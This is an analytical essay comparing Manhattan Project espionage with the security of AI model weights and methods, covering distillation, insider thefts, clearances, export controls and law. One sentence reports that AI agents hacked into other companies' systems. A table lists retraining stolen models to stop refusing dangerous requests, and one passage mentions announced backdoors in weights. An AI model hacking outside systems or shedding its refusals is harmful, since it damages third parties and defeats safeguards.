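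## How the atomic spy precedent is used in the debate over AI labs, 2021 to 2026

Writers who warn that AI labs will lose their secrets often point to the Manhattan Project, because it took far more trouble over security than any AI company does and still lost the design of the bomb. Their argument has five steps:

1. The Manhattan Project guarded its secrets more closely than any AI lab does.
2. Soviet agents penetrated it anyway.
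3. Some governments now want AI secrets as much as Stalin wanted the bomb.
4. Those governments could use what they stole.
5. AI labs should therefore expect a determined state to steal from them.

### How well the argument holds up

Unlike the Manhattan Project, no AI lab opens its employees' mail or keeps them in a fenced town, but much of the wartime security effort went into preventing loose talk. General Groves told Congress after the war that his security force had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal staff. He had a failure to excuse, but his account fits the fact that the Army accepted a British assurance about the spy Klaus Fuchs without checking it. A company that spent less but watched its insiders more closely might do better, and its computers can record every file an employee copies. It would also need to guard against hacking. Hendrycks and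 colleagues think a spy could watch most AI companies by exploiting one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack.

Only the Soviet Union is known to have penetrated the Manhattan Project, which Ord considers the main objection to drawing a general lesson from the case. Soviet intelligence could recruit Communist sympathizers, and Ord cites an estimate that about 150 people at the University of Cambridge alone belonged to Communist cells. No foreign government seems to have that kind of following among AI researchers. But Germany and Japan hardly tried to spy on the project, so their failure is weak evidence that its defenses worked. A spy today might also act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe software should be open to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some people in the field think AI systems themselves should be free.

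American politicians and advocates have little doubt that China is determined enough. At a House hearing in April 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said China was willing to buy what it could and steal what it could not (Quaggin 2026). Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, testified that China is weak in capital, talent and chips and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. Both men wanted tougher policies, and the motive they described does not prove theft. The weaknesses Mahmood listed could just as easily push China toward methods less risky than running a spy inside a lab, such as hiring researchers or smuggling chips. But the Soviet Union used spies even though it also had legal sources, including American aid and the Smyth Report.

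China could probably use stolen material because it has skilled AI researchers and strong labs, unlike Libya, where nobody could evaluate the weapon design the country had bought. It is less clear whether Chinese researchers would gain much from stolen methods they might soon have found themselves, and whether they have enough chips to use them. Stolen weights avoid much of this difficulty because the thief only has to run the model, but they start to go out of date once the lab they were stolen from trains a better one.

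Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that some theft is likely, not how much a state would take or how much sooner it would catch up. Soviet agents took about 10,000 pages from the atomic program, and the most careful estimates are that this saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

### Missing thefts and missing successes

The known cases are also a biased sample of attempts to keep secrets, because undiscovered thefts make the defenders look more successful than they were. Historians know about most of the atomic spies because Soviet printers duplicated some cipher pages, a clerk defected in Ottawa and an archivist later brought out notes from KGB files. Without the decrypted Soviet cables, Theodore Hall might still be remembered as a loyal physicist.

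The record is also biased in the other direction. It underrepresents secrets that nobody stole, because a program that keeps its secrets produces no trial or defector and so attracts few historians of espionage. The hydrogen bomb is a partial exception. Historians looked for a spy behind the Soviet two-stage design and found better evidence that Soviet physicists had worked it out themselves, almost three years after the Americans. Other programs may have kept secrets that outsiders still don't know existed.

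Suppose historians know of thefts from four out of ten secret programs. Undetected spies may have stolen from all, some or none of the other six, so the true rate for the ten could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. Studying the four known cases more closely would not narrow that range. If historians had chosen some of the ten because a spy had made them famous, the rate for all secret programs could be below 40 percent.

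The same uncertainty applies to AI labs. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### Four lessons from the same history

#### Scale matters more than secrets

One argument from 2021 is that spying matters less if AI progress comes mainly from scaling known methods with more chips and data. In that case, AI would have no simple, valuable idea comparable to implosion for a spy to steal. Spies could still pass on engineering details, but a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying is tacit and would be hard to steal.

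Later evidence supports the emphasis on scale but not the conclusion that spying matters less. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. But scale also makes weights more attractive to a thief, because the result of all the spending on computing power is stored in a file. Better methods have also mattered a great deal. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that such improvements had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months.

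Stolen training methods could also weaken export controls by letting Chinese labs do more with the chips they can get. During the war, the United States and Britain similarly tried to corner the world's uranium, but the plutonium route let the Soviets manage with poorer ore.

#### Safety work cannot wait

Ord estimated in 2022 that key ideas would leak within two months to two years, which fits two of the best-documented cases. The MAUD report was ready in July 1941, and John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary in September. American chemists isolated plutonium early in 1941, and in March 1943 Igor Kurchatov learned from stolen papers that plutonium might work in a bomb.

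Ord was responding to a proposal to make AI more powerful first and work on safety just before it reached human-level general intelligence. He argued that rivals would probably be so close behind by then that the two kinds of research must proceed together. His range is based on ideas that did leak, so it probably overstates how reliably secrets escape. But by 2026 rivals were following the leading American models within months, as he had feared. Published papers, hiring and independent work may explain this better than spying does.

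#### Lock down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their secrets to China. He worried most about algorithmic secrets, because he expected researchers to discover the most important ones within a year or two. He cited the German physicists who wrongly rejected graphite, while the Americans kept their own result quiet, as an example of how much a single secret could be worth. He wanted isolated data centers, strict vetting and government help.

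The graphite story is weaker support for locking down AI labs than it seems, because Germany did little spying on the American program. Keeping a result out of the journals was enough to keep it from Germany, but might not be enough against a state that recruits insiders. Locking down a lab also cannot stop rivals from learning from the products it sells, and such learning has since become the main American complaint against Chinese AI companies.

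#### Do not try to keep out a superpower

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2025 that security good enough to stop a superpower is implausible. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would drive talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather protect labs against terrorists and employees who might release dangerous weights to the public, because nobody could undo such a release.

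They also expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one country control over the rest. They think trying to seal off a project would make an attack more likely. One of their cheaper suggestions would exploit the kind of suspicion Stalin had of his own spies' reports. A company could announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it had, so that a thief would hesitate to rely on the stolen weights.

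Some critics have focused on the sabotage theory. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that governments could not see each other's progress clearly enough for it to work. Other specialists still want to defend labs against states. For the paper *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible security measures by importance, and they put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first. Gekker and several co-authors work for security companies that could profit from the recommendations, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

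Hendrycks and colleagues may also be setting the standard too high, because a lab does not have to keep a secret forever. If its rivals would find the same method in four months anyway, the lab only needs to keep it secret for four months.

### What investigators have confirmed

An insider committed the clearest AI theft so far. In January 2026 a federal court in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Fox News' *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, he took thousands of confidential pages on Google's AI infrastructure, including chip designs and software for training advanced models. He uploaded them to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies and starting his own.

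Ding's material resembled the plans of an atomic plant more than the design of a bomb, because it covered the infrastructure for producing AI models rather than a finished model. Prosecutors said he hoped to use it to build AI systems in China and attract investors. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, told senators that Ding later built a company with it. Neither claim shows that the theft saved Chinese developers any time. The conviction also doesn't show that an intelligence service recruited him, since economic espionage requires only that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

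On 21 July 2026, witnesses warned the House Intelligence Committee about spies in AI labs. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because terrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no new theft disclosed by the witnesses. It notes that the White House had told security agencies to help protect AI but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

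As of December 2026, no state theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The leaked weights that RAND counted in 2024 ended up on the open internet, and nobody has traced those leaks to a government. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft by any hostile party are known. She reports that Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for details of every known attempt by China or other hostile parties. Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead with a single click. His request suggests that even a senior member of the House committee on China did not know how many attempts there had been.

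### Why distillation resembles reverse engineering

Most of the public accusations instead concern distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. American suspicion grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones at a much lower claimed cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By June, members of Congress were citing reports that Alibaba had also targeted Anthropic, according to *US warns China stealing AI secrets*.

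The White House has made similar accusations. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) drew on in a November report with the House committee on China. The two committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. China has repeatedly denied stealing American intellectual property. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some witnesses at the June hearing also cautioned against broad measures against China.

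At a House hearing in March 2026, Representative Andrew Garbarino described DeepSeek's methods as "illicitly reverse engineering" American capabilities, according to *US warns of China AI, robot threat*. "Reverse engineering" is a fairly accurate term. Andrei Tupolev's engineers measured the parts of a B-29 and then had to make their own parts. Someone distilling a model studies what it does and then trains another model to do the same. Both methods require engineers, equipment and a good deal of the copier's own knowledge, and neither produces an exact copy.

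Tupolev had more to work with than a company distilling a model, because he could take the aircraft apart, while the company sees only the model's answers. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model. The false accounts make distillation more like spying than Tupolev's work was, but they gave access to a product on sale, not to a lab's internal files.

Distillation also leaves evidence that a spy might avoid leaving, because the targeted company handles every request and can look for suspicious patterns. The company can close accounts or show less of a model's reasoning. But it cannot shut out every imitator without turning away customers, and imitators can try again with each new model it sells.

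David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the June hearing that distillation let Chinese companies "leapfrog" years of research. Copying a rival's answers does save a company some of the cost of research, but it mainly helps the company catch up. To move ahead, the company would need ideas or resources of its own.

An example in the November report is hard to explain by distillation alone. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as the American model Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so Zhipu would have had trouble collecting its outputs on a large scale. Zhipu may have distilled other American models, made its own advances, or done both.

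### Four years and four months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Leads in AI are far shorter. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. Many of the leading open models were Chinese, so this is a rough guide to China's position. Epoch also found a median lead of about seven weeks at the top of its index of AI capabilities, which mostly measures competition among American companies because they have usually held first place.

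The United States officially estimated that four spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The table shows what a saving of exactly 18 months would mean if each lead already reflected it.

| Lead | Observed length | Length without the theft | Share removed by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| American over Soviet atomic bomb | 48 months | 66 months | 27 percent |
| Best AI models over best open models | About 4 months | About 22 months | 82 percent |
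| Top of Epoch's index | About 7 weeks | About 85 weeks | 92 percent |

The United States would have kept almost three-quarters of its original lead on the atomic bomb. If theft saved the developers of open models 18 months, they would have been nearly two years behind without it. That is hard to believe of companies with so many capable researchers, though nobody can rule it out. If theft had instead shortened the AI lead by the same proportion as the atomic lead, it would have saved them about six weeks.

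A follower only four months behind the leader could save at most four months through a new theft, not 18, and would then need its own research to keep up. The gap, and so the possible saving, could be somewhat longer than four months, because public comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. With a gap this short, information that takes two years to leak, at the slow end of Ord's range, would usually be useless by the time it arrived.

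The value of a few months is also uncertain. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, four months of better methods is equivalent to having about 40 percent more computing power, and 18 months is equivalent to having nearly five times the computing power. A well-funded rival could perhaps make up for a four-month gap by buying more chips, though export controls would make this harder for China.

Theorists disagree about whether narrowing the gap between rival AI developers would itself be dangerous. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers in a close race have more reason to neglect safety. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that a close race can sometimes be safer, because a developer far behind may take extreme risks to have any chance of winning.

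A four-month lead would matter much more if AI systems began to do most AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical tenfold speedup that would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, four months of progress would equal 40 months at today's rate, almost as long as the American lead in the atomic bomb. A spy who stole the weights at the start could let a rival begin the same process at nearly the same time, if the rival had enough chips to run them.

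## How private AI labs differ from government weapons programs

An AI lab has to protect a lead of a few months, with far less legal power than General Groves had when he ran the Manhattan Project. It also sells access to the models it is trying to protect. Most of the differences between labs and weapons programs make secrets harder to keep, but a few make it easier. The evidence for some of these differences is weak.

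### Several companies instead of one program

The Manhattan Project had a single owner that could set the same rules at every site. The United States has several frontier labs, and a spy who wants a method they all use has to get into just one of them. Suppose five labs use the same secret method and each has a 10 percent chance of losing it to a spy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it that year is about 41 percent.

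Competition also discourages security, because a lab that slows its researchers down with extra checks may fall behind one that doesn't. Gekker and colleagues think states pose threats that no company can handle alone, and they want public investment in protections that a company could not justify commercially. But competing labs already hide their work from each other, which also hides it from foreign governments. A method that only one lab has found may be about as safe as it would be in a national program, but a method known to several labs is more exposed.

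### Hiring without clearances

The government gives security clearances to people who need classified information. A company can't get a clearance for an engineer just because the engineer can copy its model weights, so labs have to vet people themselves, without access to intelligence files.

Private AI labs have begun to take espionage seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI group. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that job applicants using false identities had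 already targeted it and that it expected more.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a possible insider case. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the accused man had joined OpenAI in 2025. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, an offense that does not require a link to a foreign government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, nevertheless said the case showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI or stay close to it, according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). If the accusation is true, an employee bugged an office used for highly confidential meetings, but it is still unclear who would have listened.

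Private AI labs' lack of security clearances makes their secrets harder to keep, though perhaps not by much. Klaus Fuchs and Jonathan Pollard were both cleared to see secrets they passed on, and Theodore Hall decided to spy only after he started work at Los Alamos.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers at AI labs can resign and join a competitor, whereas physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War had no rival American bomb project to join. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Departing employees may not take files with them, but they remember which experiments failed. This mobility makes methods harder to keep secret, although much of what leaks this way probably goes to other American companies.

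Like private AI labs, the Manhattan Project relied on scientists born abroad, such as Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, yet five of the seven best-documented spies who worked on it in North America were American. But many of the wartime scientists had fled the enemy, while a Chinese researcher in California may have parents in China whom officials there can threaten. Anthropic warned that outsiders could pressure its employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

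### Penalties and money

Someone who passes Restricted Data to a foreign country intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life. Theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years per count, as ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* notes, and economic espionage carries up to fifteen. The gap is smaller in practice, since Fuchs got fourteen years, and Alfred Frauenknecht got four and a half for the Mirage drawings. Lighter maximum penalties probably make AI secrets somewhat harder to keep, but few spies are likely to compare sentences before they start.

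Money may matter more than it did in the 1940s, when most atomic spies acted out of conviction. A Chinese company paid Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, $14,800 a month plus bonuses and stock options, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Adjusted for inflation, that monthly salary was roughly twice the most that Israel paid Pollard.

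Ding's case alone cannot show that greed has replaced ideology as the motive for spying, and many lab employees own shares worth far more than his salary, which should make them harder to bribe. Payments also leave records, so a paid thief is easier to trace than one who acts out of belief. However, Google confronted Ding only after he had uploaded more than 500 files over about a year. He had copied the files' contents into a notes program and converted the notes to PDFs, which apparently helped him evade the company's monitoring.

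### Investors and journals

In 1944 officials told seven members of Congress what the bomb project's money was for. By contrast, American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their main risks, and Anthropic's filing for its share sale ran to 335 pages. Labs also publish things that no law requires. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed in a 186-page risk report that it had built an unreleased model more capable than its best public one. A weapons program would have tried to hide such a model. These disclosures make it harder to conceal that a capability is feasible, but they reveal little about how to achieve it.

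AI research grew up in universities, where scientists published freely, as nuclear physicists did until 1940. Commercial secrecy has since replaced some of that openness. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Trade-secret law gives companies limited protection, because it punishes theft but lets anyone who independently discovers a method use or publish it. Nuclear weapons information classed as Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret whoever produces it. The AI field's publishing habits and the lack of a comparable law make its methods harder to keep secret.

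### A product on sale

Armed forces guard their warheads and rarely let outsiders near them, whereas AI companies let millions of strangers query their models, which makes distillation possible. AI companies also run popular models on thousands of servers, often in another company's data centers. Every running copy needs the weights, so each server is another place where they must be protected. Gekker and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a tamper-resistant module and using confidential computing, in which special hardware shields them while the model runs.

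Companies can reduce this exposure by limiting who gets a model. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Such limits make a lab more like a government weapons program, but the lab gives up revenue while they last.

### What a thief could do with stolen weights

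A stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material, but stolen model weights are a finished product. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. Spies could copy it in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, and it would fit in the memory of a single server with eight advanced chips of 192 gigabytes each.

| Time | What the thief could do | Skill | Hardware |
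|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Run the model and ask it anything, unseen by the lab | A few experienced engineers, or more if they must work out the architecture | One server |
| First week | Begin training it to stop refusing dangerous requests | Some | A few servers |
| After six months | Run tens of thousands of copies for hacking, analysis or research | Some | Thousands of chips |
| After six months | Adapt it to secret data, or train new models on its outputs | Substantial | Hundreds of chips or more |
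| After the next model appears | Keep using it where it is good enough | Little | The same chips |
| After the next model appears | Match the new model | High, unless the spies steal again | A very large training center |

The first steps in using a stolen model take little skill or equipment, but running it at scale takes many chips. If one server can run 40 copies at a useful speed, running 40,000 copies takes 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. Chips are easier to get than plutonium because companies sell them, and a rival AI developer already owns many. But any chip the rival uses for the stolen model is unavailable for its own, so it gains only to the extent that the stolen model is better.

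A state without an AI industry could also benefit from stealing a model's weights. Libya could not use the warhead design it had bought, but a similar state with a few engineers and servers could use stolen weights within days. Because such a state could download an open model about four months behind the best for free, theft would be most useful to it if the developer had withheld the stolen model as too dangerous.

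The advantage gained by stealing a model's weights can fade quickly. Someone who took the weights of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 would have had no better than the company's second-best model by 14 August, nine weeks later. The stolen model could stay useful longer for some purposes, such as finding flaws in software, although defenders with the newer model might already have fixed many of them.

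### What American law requires

As of December 2026, no federal law classifies AI research from the moment it is created or requires labs to employ cleared staff. Outside government contracts, no general federal law sets a security standard for model weights. Trade-secret law gives labs some incentive to protect their work, because it covers only owners who took reasonable steps to keep the secret. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection.

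The federal government took several other steps in 2026. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), a hearing transcript, describes the first.

| Date | Measure | Content | Binding on labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | Classified tests of AI cyber abilities and a voluntary plan for early government access to models | No |
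| 12 June | Export-control order | No foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until 30 June |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| 29 September | Executive order | Agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI and propose a legal definition within 60 days | No |

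Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "super intelligence" accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and other companies attended but did not sign, although Microsoft's data centers run models for other developers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Both outlets describe controls on what models might do, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, but not protections against theft of the models.

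The June export order was much stronger. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5*, the order covered even "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic responded by shutting off both models worldwide. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips. The government had shown that it could restrict a model immediately under existing law, though it has no comparable power over research that is already public.

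### Clearances for lab staff

Some security specialists want the government to vet people who handle the most sensitive AI systems. Investigators could check foreign contacts and intelligence records that a company cannot see, and officials could warn cleared employees about particular threats. Gekker and colleagues list vetting "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" as a priority, but the experts they consulted did not rank it in the top ten.

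The main objection is that labs would lose foreign talent, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, because the government normally clears only American citizens. The June export order was a small preview: Anthropic turned off its newest models for everyone, not only for foreigners, and executives and investors worried that Chinese developers were gaining time. But that order was sudden, and companies could prepare for a gradual one.

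Clearance investigators also make mistakes. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, including two spies, and investigators reject 90 percent of spies but also 2 percent of everyone else. They would turn away about 100 loyal people and still have nearly a one-in-five chance of missing at least one spy. If only the 300 people who could copy the weights or see the most valuable methods needed clearances, about six loyal people would lose access. The narrower requirement looks much easier to defend, if the lab can identify those 300 people.

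### Classifying AI research

A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act could make some AI research secret even when universities or independent researchers produced it. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have indirectly succeeded, since there are no widely publicized reports of non-state groups having a nuclear weapon. The scarcity of fissile material is probably a better explanation, and that scarcity would not help with AI.

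The Constitution is a serious obstacle to a ban on publishing AI research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a ban as a prior restraint and to apply the same demanding test as in the *Progressive* case. The judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher could find no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, which is real harm but well short of the irreparable damage the test requires.

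Courts might let the government control model weights more tightly than training algorithms. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that restricted publication of his encryption program, Snuffle. The courts gave more protection to code that people read to exchange ideas than to code that only instructs a machine, although the case left no binding precedent. Researchers discuss training algorithms much as they discussed Bernstein's program, but nobody reads trillions of weights to exchange ideas. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily control weights, which a thief can use immediately, than algorithms, which would help a capable rival for years.

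They also think Congress would have to authorize such a system, and that normal rulemaking might be too slow for AI. Enforcement could backfire because a public trial may expose more secrets than the original leak. The government has a firmer basis for restricting people who agree to the restrictions in advance. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. Contracts like his could cover lab employees on government projects, but they would not stop outsiders or Chinese researchers from publishing the same idea.

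### A government-run project

The most ambitious proposal is to move frontier AI development into a government project. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some version of this would happen by 2027 or 2028. Such a project could use isolated sites and professional counterintelligence, and it would not need to sell its models or reassure shareholders. Government ownership would also avoid much of the constitutional problem, because the government can classify its own work.

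The history of the weapons laboratories gives reason to doubt that government control would protect AI secrets. The Manhattan Project lost secrets under military control, and the Rudman panel later condemned the Energy Department's security. Putting the best researchers and models in one place would also give spies a more valuable target. An isolated site might drive away people who could earn more elsewhere, whereas Groves had a world war to help him persuade scientists to move to the desert.

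Buying the labs would also be expensive. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic alone at more than $1 trillion, over twenty times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The government could instead offer AI companies contracts like those it used during World War II, when it paid private companies such as DuPont to build and run plants under Army rules. This would cost less and keep existing teams together, but the companies would probably still want to sell products based on the same methods.

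### What secrecy would cost safety research

Secrecy can help safety research by preserving a lead, which gives researchers time for safety work. Ord feared that spying would take that time away. It also makes sense to keep some safety findings secret, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon.

Security clearances and compartmentalization would also keep out people who might find a model's faults. An outside auditor of a classified project would need a clearance and could publish little. A safety researcher might not be allowed to learn how a model was trained, even though the training could be why it misbehaves. Officials can also misuse secrecy. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify papers on experiments with human subjects that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

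One compromise would be to keep weights and the most valuable training methods secret while publishing test results and safety techniques. Sorting methods into these two groups would be hard. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly as work on AI safety. The method later helped companies turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. If the researchers had kept it secret, rival labs might have taken longer to build popular products, but they would have lacked one of the main tools for controlling those products.
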